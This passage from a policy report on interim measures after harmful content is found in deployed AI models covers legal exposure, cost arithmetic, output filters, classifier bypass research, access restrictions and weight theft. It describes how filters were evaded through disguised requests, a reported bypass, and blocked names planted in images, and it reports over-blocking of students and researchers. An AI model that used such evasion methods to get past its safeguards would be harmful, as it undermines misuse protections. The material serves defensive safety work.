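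It is less certain whether a model trained on such images is itself illegal. Both countries' definitions include stored data that is "capable of conversion" into an image. Legislators wrote those words for ordinary image files, which always open as the same picture. A model needs a prompt and some random input to produce an image, and it may never reproduce one from its training data. But if it had memorised a training image closely enough to reproduce it when prompted, a prosecutor could argue that the weights contained the image in another form, much as GEMA argued about song lyrics.

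The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government later added a power to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability. The developer's lawyers need to check which of these provisions are in force.

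The words "made or adapted" matter to the developer in Case C because they clearly cover a model fine-tuned to produce abuse images, but fit a general image model less well if its developer didn't know what was in the training data. That protection becomes weaker once the material is found, because a developer that keeps distributing the model can no longer say it didn't know. EU lawmakers have also focused on a system's purpose. In June 2026 Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make naked pictures of people from ordinary photographs (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

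None of these laws lets a developer delay compliance until a convenient retraining date. The developer has to stop serving the weights if its lawyers can't say with confidence that holding and serving them is lawful.

### Thresholds for hazardous knowledge

In Case B, the developer isn't breaking a law simply because its model understands biology. For such cases, several large developers have published safety frameworks in which they list dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model has them.

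The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft for models past a certain threshold. A model passed this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also covered Case B, where the company finds that a model has passed the threshold before the required safeguards are ready. Anthropic could use simpler interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it would take the model out of service and replace it with one below the threshold until the safeguards were ready.

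The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a similar threshold. It rated a model "High" in biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI had to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

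That clause shows the main weakness of these frameworks. The company that would lose money by withdrawing a model writes the threshold, runs the tests and can change the rules. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the developer in Case B should use the version in force on the day it discovers the content and keep to it throughout the incident. Loosening a threshold partway through would look terrible to a regulator, probably with good reason.

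The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives outsiders a larger role. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it have to assess several named risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept, with a margin for error. If a model exceeds the level they set, they have to reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They also report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office.

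Both the frameworks and the code require the developer to judge the model with its interim controls running. The developer must assess the residual risk, which is the harm still expected with filters and restrictions in place. It can therefore keep a model with dangerous knowledge in service, but it needs evidence that the controls hold up against people trying to defeat them. The specialists' results with the filters off show only why the controls are necessary.

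### Comparing the cost of waiting

Where the law leaves a choice, the developer can compare the harm it expects while waiting with the cost of retraining early. Suppose the interim controls let 100 harmful outputs through before the scheduled retraining, and bringing the retraining forward would add $40 million to its cost. If the early version could replace the model almost at once, waiting would be cheaper only if

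$$N \times h < C$$

where N is the number of harmful outputs, h the average harm from each and C the extra cost of retraining early. When most outputs do nothing but a few could be disastrous, h is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

| Assumed harm from each output | Expected harm from 100 outputs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2 million | Wait |
| $400,000 | $40 million | Equal |
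| 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster | $10 million | Wait |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster | $100 million | Retrain early |

$20,000 might be a reasonable estimate of the harm from one privacy leak. Without a filter, the model in Case A would leak the record about 2,100 times in 210 days, for an expected harm of $42 million, slightly more than the cost of early retraining. A filter that stopped 99% of the leaks would reduce this to $420,000. Almost all the benefit comes from the filter, which the developer can deploy long before it could finish a new model.

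The last two rows differ only in the assumed probability of a disaster, which nobody has measured. The break-even point is 1 in 25,000, and specialists' estimates could easily fall on either side of it, so the comparison can't settle Case B by itself. The average also doesn't show the most likely outcome. If each of 100 outputs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 99% chance that waiting does no damage and a 1% chance that it costs $10 billion. A developer that waited and saw no damage would therefore have learned very little about whether waiting was the right decision.

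Early retraining also takes time, and harmful outputs continue until the new model is ready. If they occur at a steady rate, a new model ready on day 90 would prevent about 57 of the 100 outputs. At $1 million of expected harm each, preventing them is still worth more than $40 million. If the new model isn't ready until day 150, it would prevent only about 29, and early retraining would not be worth its cost.

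Withdrawing the model for the whole period would prevent all 100. On the same assumption, a full withdrawal would be better than leaving the model in service if it cost less than about $476,000 a day in lost revenue and losses to users. Withdrawing only the dangerous function would usually cost much less, so the developer should estimate the cost of a partial withdrawal before it debates retraining.

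These sums don't account for who is harmed. The developer saves $40 million by waiting, while the patient or the public suffers the harm, so a result that favours waiting doesn't make it fair to them. Compensation can help after a privacy leak but not after a pandemic. The sums also leave out the law. A company can't lawfully keep images of child abuse even if the fine would be smaller than its computing bill. Finally, the sums are valid only if retraining works, which is doubtful in Case B.

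### Deciding the three cases

In Case A the model can stay in service, with conditions. On the day the record is found, the developer should block every answer about the patient, even harmless ones, and keep that block until it has tested a more precise filter. It should reply to the patient within a month, set a retraining date in writing and record why an earlier date would be disproportionate. It shouldn't give the weights to any new partner in the meantime. If testers can still get the record out after a week of repairs, the developer should take the model down until they can't. The developer may still be in breach of Article 9 of the GDPR, so it should have a replacement model ready in case a regulator rejects its reasoning.

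In Case B the developer should immediately withhold answers in the dangerous area from general users. The rest of the service can continue if tests by people trying to defeat the controls show that the residual risk doesn't exceed the developer's published threshold. If the risk does exceed it, or if the developer can't separate the dangerous answers from the others, the developer should replace the model with an earlier one that falls below the threshold. The developer shouldn't spend $40 million on early retraining until it has some reason to think the new model won't have the same knowledge. Stronger controls are likely to be a better use of the money.

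In Case C the developer should take the image model out of service the same day. It has no tested way to stop the model from generating new abuse images, it may not be allowed to run the tests, and its lawyers can't yet say whether the weights are legal. The decision should not depend on the cost comparison. The model should return to service only if the developer has written legal advice that serving it is lawful and authorised testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Getting both may take longer than training a new model on clean data, so the developer should start preparing that data immediately.

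## Filtering requests and outputs

The language model in Cases A and B can stay in service only if filters keep the content from users. A filter can check the request before the model receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. The choice depends mostly on whether the developer knows the exact words to look for. Error rates also matter, because a filter that is right 99.9% of the time still makes about 10,000 mistakes in 10 million requests.

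### Following one request through four filters

Suppose the patient in Case A is named Martin Hale, and a stranger asks the model what is wrong with him. The unfiltered model sometimes answers, "Martin Hale, born 3 May 1961, has had type 2 diabetes since 2014 and takes metformin."

The simplest filter is a list of blocked names, which a developer can have running within hours. The software searches the request and the answer for "Martin Hale" and returns a fixed message if it finds the name, however the model words the diagnosis. But the filter also blocks text about anyone else named Martin Hale, and it misses a misspelt name or a question about "the man who owns the bakery on Mill Lane".

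A matching filter looks for the record's text instead. The developer cuts the record into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words and stores a keyed hash of each, so that the filter doesn't hold a readable copy. The filter cuts up every answer the same way and blocks any that shares a run with the record. If the record contains "has had type 2 diabetes since 2014 and", the filter blocks an answer that repeats those words but still allows answers about other people named Martin Hale.

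Exact matching fails when the wording changes. "He became diabetic in 2014" and its German equivalent, "Er ist seit 2014 Diabetiker", give the stranger much the same information as the record, but neither shares a run of eight words with it. Matching shorter runs would catch a few more paraphrases, but it would also flag innocent answers, since a phrase like "has had type 2 diabetes" appears in many of them. A translation may share no words with the original.

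General rules can filter personal information without mentioning Hale specifically. A program first labels the names, dates, places and medical terms in an answer, a technique called named-entity recognition. A rule then masks certain combinations, such as a person's name next to an illness, so the answer might read "[name], born [date], has had [condition] since 2014". This protects people who have never complained. It fails if the answer is just "Type 2 diabetes, since 2014" and the name appears only in the question, unless the software checks the question too. It may also mask an illness that a politician has discussed on television.

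A trained classifier is a smaller AI model that has learned from examples what to block. It scores the user's question, then keeps scoring the answer as the main model writes it, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. A good classifier can catch rewordings that exact matching misses. The developer should train it on invented records in the same format as the real one, because the classifier might memorise the real record too.

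| Filter | Content it suits | What it tends to miss | Who it blocks by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked names | One person's data, in an emergency | Misspellings, nicknames, descriptions | People with the same name |
| Matching known text | Lyrics, book passages, code, exact records | Paraphrase, translation, short extracts | People quoting common phrases |
| General rules | Phone numbers, addresses and health data about many people | Answers that leave out the name | People asking about public figures |
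| Trained classifiers | Hazardous knowledge, reworded personal data | Requests in disguise | Students, doctors and researchers |

Case B needs a trained classifier because no name or source text identifies the dangerous knowledge. In Case C, a matching filter would catch only close copies of catalogued images. Training and testing an image classifier could require images that the developer cannot legally hold.

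### GitHub's filter for copied code

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, has one of the longest-running matching filters. In June 2022, GitHub gave customers an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, according to its *Preview* (2022).

According to Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, each suggestion passes through a server between the model and the user. Software there strips out the spaces and line breaks and compares the rest with an index of public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, Copilot discards the suggestion and moves to the next one in the queue. The server also applies a general rule that cuts off answers containing email addresses, IP addresses or passwords written into code.

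About 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. Matches are much more common when Copilot has little context, as in a new, empty file, so an average over all users understates the rate for people starting a project. The figure also excludes copied code that the model has altered enough to avoid a match.

The index also has gaps, because GitHub refreshes it only every few months and leaves out private code and code hosted elsewhere. These gaps are less of a problem in Case A, where the developer has the record. The length limit is a bigger problem there, because the whole answer about Hale is under 100 characters, so a 150-character filter would let it through. Discarding an answer and taking the next one is also riskier for a medical record than for code, because the next answer may give the same diagnosis in different words.

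GitHub concluded that blocking didn't cover every use and planned to show developers where matching code came from and under what licence. Showing the source makes sense for code, which a user may have permission to copy, but pointing a stranger to the source of Hale's record would only add to the harm.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when it tried to write "David Mayer". Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor (Ars Technica, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, 2024). ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood went to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements.

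The block was crude because it ended the conversation whatever the user was asking. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block didn't apply to OpenAI's API. Anyone could also stop ChatGPT from processing an image or web page by putting a blocked name in it. At least one name, "David Mayer", was blocked by mistake. OpenAI told reporters that a tool had wrongly flagged it for privacy protection, according to the Deccan Herald.

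The list also put the names of the people on it in the news, though it may have been meant to protect them. OpenAI hadn't published the list, but users worked out much of it by trying names and sharing what they found. Ars Technica then inferred that the others on the list had probably complained about false statements as well.

### Why the French regulator prefers general rules

CNIL recommends general rules that prevent a system from generating personal data, rather than a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. If a system isn't meant to produce personal data, the rules should detect such data in its answers and replace it with a pseudonym. If that isn't possible, a developer can consider using a blacklist, but must keep it secure and assess how it changes the model's outputs.

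A stolen list would reveal who had objected, but an attacker may also be able to find out by asking about a thousand people and noting which names produce an unusual refusal. CNIL warns that a filter can make this kind of inference easier by changing the statistical pattern of the answers. Hale is better protected if he gets the same treatment as every other private person, because a refusal about him then doesn't reveal that he objected.

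This conflicts somewhat with being open about filters. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for hiding one group of safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model and made them visible. The safeguards restricted help with developing advanced AI. A developer can avoid both problems by announcing that its service withholds health information about private individuals, without saying whose requests led to the rule.

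In Case A the developer still has to start with a list, because a list can be running on day 0, while a good general rule takes longer. Once the rule passes its tests, the name can be removed from the list or kept as a hidden second check that returns the same message as the rule. The list should contain only what the software needs. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people who want to stop ChatGPT from giving out their data have to send proof of identity and links to the relevant conversations. This material should never be stored with the filter.

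CNIL (2025) proposed putting robust filters in the system around the model. The 2026 guidance adds that if other companies use the model, its supplier must give them the means to apply such filters.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow, and train classifiers on artificial examples based on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer. On 5,000 real conversations, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

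The researchers chose the thresholds by limiting false alarms, then finding the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. That is reasonable for a commercial product, but a developer in Case B should first decide how many dangerous answers it can tolerate, then accept the false alarms that result.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people could get past this design by disguising the request or the answer so that neither looked harmful on its own. Two such methods lowered an older Claude model's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the researchers expected attackers to find methods that lowered performance less, so they replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request.

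This caught more but took 50% more computing to run. To reduce that, the final version first screens exchanges with a probe on the model's internal activity, which takes almost no computing. Only the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Paid testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers recorded a serious gap if a single method of attack worked on at least six questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

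| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | Serious gaps found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions, and the one serious gap took 30 hours to find. The fall in cost and the low refusal rate are impressive. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker because the counts are small. If it had been as easy to break as the oldest version, testers would still have found one gap or none about 12% of the time. The paid testers also found no method that worked on all eight questions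 for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 is a better example to follow in Case B. It launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later the company had rewritten the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

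The developer in Case B can follow the same order, blocking the whole field on day 0 and narrowing the block once it has evidence. Until then, many innocent people lose access. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters blocked or redirected their questions. A developer that wants outsiders to check its model has to give them separate access.

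Filters also need constant repair. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's computer-security safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that one technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately blocks some computer-security requests that are probably harmless, to keep a wide safety margin. It had found no critical-severity bypass. Even so, in November the company paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

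### Errors in ten million requests a day

None of these studies gives the share of dangerous requests that a filter would stop in ordinary use, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose that 10 of the 10 million daily requests seek the content and the filter stops 95% of them. On average, half a request gets through each day, or

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 210 = 105$$

in the 210 days before retraining. That is a large improvement on 2,100. In Case A it still means that a stranger reads Hale's record every two days.

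Now suppose the filter also blocks 0.1% of innocent requests. That is about 10,000 a day, compared with 9.5 correct blocks, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

About 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the filter isn't badly made. Innocent requests outnumber the others by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. Halving that rate to 0.05% would still leave 5,000 false alarms a day, and roughly 1 alarm in 500 would be real.

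Such weak evidence can justify withholding an answer, especially if another model can supply a safe one, but it doesn't justify closing someone's account or calling the police. Staff also couldn't read 10,000 conversations a day, and doing so would create a privacy problem.

Narrow filters largely avoid this problem. If 100 requests a day are about Hale and 10 of them would draw out the record, then 1 in 10 blocks is correct when the filter blocks every answer about him, not counting people who share his name. Large numbers of false alarms are mainly a problem in Case B, where the classifier has to judge every question that touches on biology.

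### People who keep trying

A determined person won't stop at one refusal. If each try has a 5% chance of getting past the filter and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

| Share of requests the filter stops | Expected to get through in 210 days | Chance of success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105 | 92% |
| 99% | 21 | 39% |
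| 99.9% | 2 | 5% |

Real attempts aren't independent. The same request sent 50 times may fail every time, because the classifier will probably give it the same score. But people learn from refusals, and once they find wording that works, they can reuse and share it. The 92% figure is therefore a rough estimate, which could be too high for a casual user and too low for a skilled one.

Using two filters helps if they make different mistakes. Two filters that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25% if their errors were unrelated, which would reduce the 105 to about 5. Errors usually overlap, since a cleverly disguised request may fool both filters. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the internal probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which helps explain why they combined the probe with a classifier.

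Account monitoring reduces the chance of getting past the filter more easily. If the filter catches 95% of attempts and the developer suspends an account after three alarms, the chance of getting a request through before suspension is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Making 50 attempts would take 17 accounts.

Monitoring also makes the alarms more useful. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 people who make 100 each. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 15 innocent people a day would set off three or more alarms by chance. If one person makes all ten dangerous requests, that account will almost certainly set off at least three as well. Staff then have about 16 accounts to review, including the dangerous one, instead of 10,000 alarms.

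In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because a nurse or a biology student may set off the filter all day. More than 15 innocent accounts would therefore be flagged, and a person should review each case before closing an account. Patient attackers can also stay under the limit by making two tries a day. A second limit of ten alarms a month would catch them, but by then they would have had about a 40% chance of success. Monitoring would not catch ten different people who make one try each, and a business customer may send thousands of people's requests through a single account.

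Developers can also make each attempt to get past a filter more expensive. Anthropic lets users edit a blocked message and try again, but it charges for some refusals, including those from its biology classifier, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Innocent users pay for those refusals too, so the company limits the charge to categories where false alarms are rarest.

### The content is still in the weights

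The main objection to any filter is that it leaves the content in the model. If the filter fails, or someone steals the weights, the content is as easy to extract as it was before the filter was added. Bogen and colleagues add that suppression can never be perfect, because no technical method can anticipate everything people might do with an answer.

This objection is decisive wherever the content itself is the problem, regardless of who sees it. That covers the illegal images in Case C, memorised lyrics under the Munich ruling, and any model that a regulator has ordered destroyed. The objection is also decisive for open-weight models, because users can run them without the filters.

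The objection is much weaker in Case A, because most of the harm to Hale comes from strangers reading his record, and a filter can prevent nearly all of that for 210 days. The developer still needs a retraining date, because a filter that works well removes the daily complaints that would otherwise keep up the pressure to retrain. In Case B, the filter has to meet a higher standard, because one failure could be catastrophic and the filter may have to become permanent if retraining doesn't help.

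CNIL's standard is that people "cannot" get round a filter. No filter meets that standard if it is read literally, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks. The developer in Case A can only show that, for one known record, the filter is so hard to get round that nobody is likely to do it.

### Acceptance tests

The developer should set the pass marks before testing. People who didn't build the filter should run the tests, with requests that weren't used to develop it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, compared classifiers using only attacks by testers whose work hadn't gone into the training data. The pass marks below are a starting point.

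| Test | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the content | No leaks in 3,000 varied tries, with at least 300 of each type | Specialists get no more help than the published threshold allows |
| Determined attack | Outside testers fail to get the record in 100 hours | Outside testers find no method that works across the field |
| Ordinary traffic | Questions about people with the same name work normally | False alarms measured and within a limit set in advance |
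| Every route | Same result in all apps, the API, older versions and partners' services | Same |
| Filter switched off in a test | System returns no answers about the patient | System returns no answers in the blocked field |
| Hidden list | Testers can't pick out the patient from 100 invented names | Not needed |

The types in Case A should include paraphrases, translations, misspellings, descriptions without the name, and yes-or-no questions. An overall score can hide a complete failure in one of them. A filter that stops all 285 requests in English but misses all 15 in Welsh has stopped 95% of the total, but it gives no protection against requests in Welsh. If 300 tries of one type produce no leaks, that supports a leak rate below about 1% for that type, provided the tries differ from one another.

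The developer can measure false alarms by running the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, and recording what it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month. During an incident, the existing, cruder block has to stay on while this test runs.

Testing with the filter switched off matters because the filter can crash. Some systems are designed to keep answering when a safety check doesn't respond, which is convenient for users but would make Hale's record available again without anyone noticing.

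### Logs, review dates and signs of failure

A log of blocked answers doesn't include the leaks that the filter missed. If the filter misses one leak every two days on average, a random sample would need about 20 million allowed answers to contain one. In Case A, the developer can run a slower, more thorough search over every allowed answer that mentions Hale, his town or his employer. It should also send test requests through each product every hour. Each log entry should include the filter's version and the rule or score that triggered the block, so that staff can tell whether an update caused a change.

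The developer should review the filter after one day, one week and one month, then monthly until retraining. It should repeat the acceptance tests whenever it changes the model, adds a language or product, or signs a new partner. At each review, staff decide whether they can narrow the block, and a named manager signs the decision. For Case B, two months is a realistic target for the first large reduction in false alarms, going by Anthropic's experience with Fable 5.

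Some signs call for action before the next review:

- A test request gets through, or someone outside reports a leak that staff can reproduce.
- The number of blocks suddenly drops to almost nothing, which more often means a broken filter than a loss of interest.
- Many new accounts send similar requests that the filter blocks.
- Complaints from innocent users rise sharply after an update.
- Staff keep adding exceptions for particular customers.

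When someone finds a way around the filter, the developer must decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. These criteria suit Case B. In Case A, a bypass that reveals only one record would score low for breadth, even though the filter exists to block that record.

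The developer should put in writing how it will respond to a leak or bypass before one happens. In Case A, it should restore the full block on Hale's name within an hour of one confirmed leak. If a second leak gets through that block, it should take the model offline until testers can no longer get the record. In Case B, if a bypass works across the field, the developer should withdraw all biology answers before finding out whether anyone has used it.

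## Restricting access to the model and its weights

Besides filtering the model's answers, a developer can restrict who uses the model, how much they use it, and which features they get. It can put most of these restrictions in place within hours, and they are most useful while a filter is untested or has just failed. They don't affect a copy of the weights that somebody else already holds, so the developer also has to guard the weights against theft.

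### Six levels of restriction

From mildest to strictest, the main choices are:

| Restriction | What it prevents | Who bears the cost | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one feature | Attacks that depend on that feature | People who use the feature | Minutes to hours |
| Limit requests per account | Attacks that need thousands of tries | Heavy users, mostly businesses | Hours |
| Close suspect accounts | Repeated attempts by the same person | People the developer wrongly suspects | Minutes, once staff have the evidence |
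| Admit only vetted users | Misuse by strangers | Everyone not yet approved | Hours to shut people out, weeks to vet them |
| Withdraw from a country or from sale | Use by customers there, or everywhere | All of those customers | Hours, if every hosting partner acts |
| Stop internal use | Misuse and accidents inside the company | The developer's own staff and research | Hours, or longer if automated systems rely on the model |

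Customer fine-tuning is a good feature to switch off first. Many developers let businesses train a hosted model further on their own examples. Kaleem found that further training quickly restored facts that unlearning had hidden, so a customer could undo that kind of suppression by accident. The developer should also stop users from writing the opening words of the model's answer, because doing so helps users extract memorised text. In Case B, it could switch off the tools that let the model run code and work unattended for hours.

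Request limits slow down anyone who needs many tries. Someone who needs 3,000 tries to extract content that leaks once in 1,000 would take 30 days at a limit of 100 requests a day. With 30 accounts, the same person could finish in a day, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get, for example because each needs a different payment card. The limit does not protect Martin Hale in Case A if ten strangers a day each ask once.

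Staff need to look at more than one conversation to decide which accounts to close. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a system in which flagged activity can trigger a review of an account's other relevant conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional asking about similar techniques. This kind of review requires stored conversations. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use its Mythos models, which is a problem for businesses that want nothing stored. The company plans to let automated monitoring run on data that stays in the customer's own systems.

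Stopping internal use is the strictest level because employees often work with fewer filters than customers and may run AI agents that act on the company's systems. But if engineers use the affected model to write code or clean data for its replacement, ending their access could delay retraining. In Case B, the developer can limit internal use to a small, named group. In Case C, nobody should use the image model, since the legal doubts apply to employees too.

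### Vetted access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could have used the same ability to break into those systems.

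Anthropic gave model access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three tiers, and teams apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists. The public gets the more heavily safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5.2.

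This is a good example to follow in Case B, where a laboratory studying vaccines may need answers that the developer withholds from everyone else. But Anthropic took six months to get from a first group of chosen partners to the three-tier programme, and the developer in Case B has only 210 days in all. The developer should start with laboratories it already works with and open applications as soon as it can, so that small university groups with equally good reasons aren't left waiting while large, well-connected institutions get access.

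Vetting confirms a user's identity, but the user may still misuse the model later, or someone may steal their password. Each approval should therefore name the people and project it covers and expire on the planned retraining date unless staff renew it. Monitoring should stay on for approved users.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from both models, effective immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known time the US has used export controls this way.

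The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1, after 19 days.

The order came after the Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

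If Anthropic's account is accurate, the withdrawal prevented very little, because people could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The company also says the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, which makes the government's reasons hard to judge.

A developer can restrict only some of its users if it can tell them apart. It can block a country within hours using internet addresses, but these show only roughly where a user is, not their nationality. Users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. A developer that might have to withdraw from one country, for example Germany because of the Munich ruling on song lyrics, should set up and test its location checks beforehand.

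The developer also needs an agreed procedure with each hosting partner for withdrawing and restoring a model. When the June order ended, Anthropic reopened its own services first and said that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. A delay in restoring a model costs money, but if a partner is slow to withdraw one, people can still reach the hazardous or unlawful content.

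### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number at around 20 companies. The public release began on July 9, after the government approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

This disrupted customers less than Anthropic's withdrawal did, because nobody outside the preview had built anything on the new model. OpenAI also used the preview to find out whether its safeguards hindered legitimate work. OpenAI still argued that government-controlled access shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

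A limited release does little for a model that has been in service for months. In Case B, the developer can't undo what users have already learned from the model, and a sudden restriction may break products that depend on it. But the developer can stop accepting new customers on day 0, and it can apply the strictest limits to new versions, where they disrupt the fewest people.

### Amodei's announcement of November 30

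In an essay on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Amodei also wrote that the company had limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

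Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it. The delay postpones a model that doesn't exist yet and doesn't restrict any model already in use. It is separate from the release pause, which keeps finished models from the public until the filters are better, though some coverage merged the two.

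Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development but wants it to go slowly enough to be safe. The pretraining delay may do little to slow it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues, though the true figure may be slightly higher. This is a reasonable criticism of the delay as a way to slow progress, but the security benefit depends on what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks.

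A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. We can't tell from the announcement alone, but Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models, and evaluators with that access might be able to check.

Delaying a training run can also prolong the interim period. If the run that produces the retrained model in Case A started six weeks late, the wait would grow from 210 days to 252. Hale's record would leak about 420 more times without a filter, or about four more times with a filter that stopped 99% of leaks. A developer may have good reasons to delay a run, but it should weigh them against the additional leaks.

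### Why theft matters more when the filter works

Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without its filter, so the better the filter, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft. A rough estimate for Case B is

$$R = (1-f)S + TM$$

where R is the probability of a disaster, S is what that probability would be from the unfiltered service over the interim period, and f is the share of it that the filter removes. T is the probability that somebody steals the weights, and M is the probability that a theft then leads to disaster.

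Suppose the chance of harm through the service is 1%, the chance that the weights are stolen is 1%, and the chance that a theft leads to harm is 5%. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Without a filter, the total risk is about 1.05%, and theft accounts for about a twentieth of it. A filter that removes 99% of the service risk cuts the total to about 0.06%, and theft then accounts for five-sixths of it.

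| Controls in place | Risk from the service | Risk from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| Filter removes 99% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Filter removes 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.051% |
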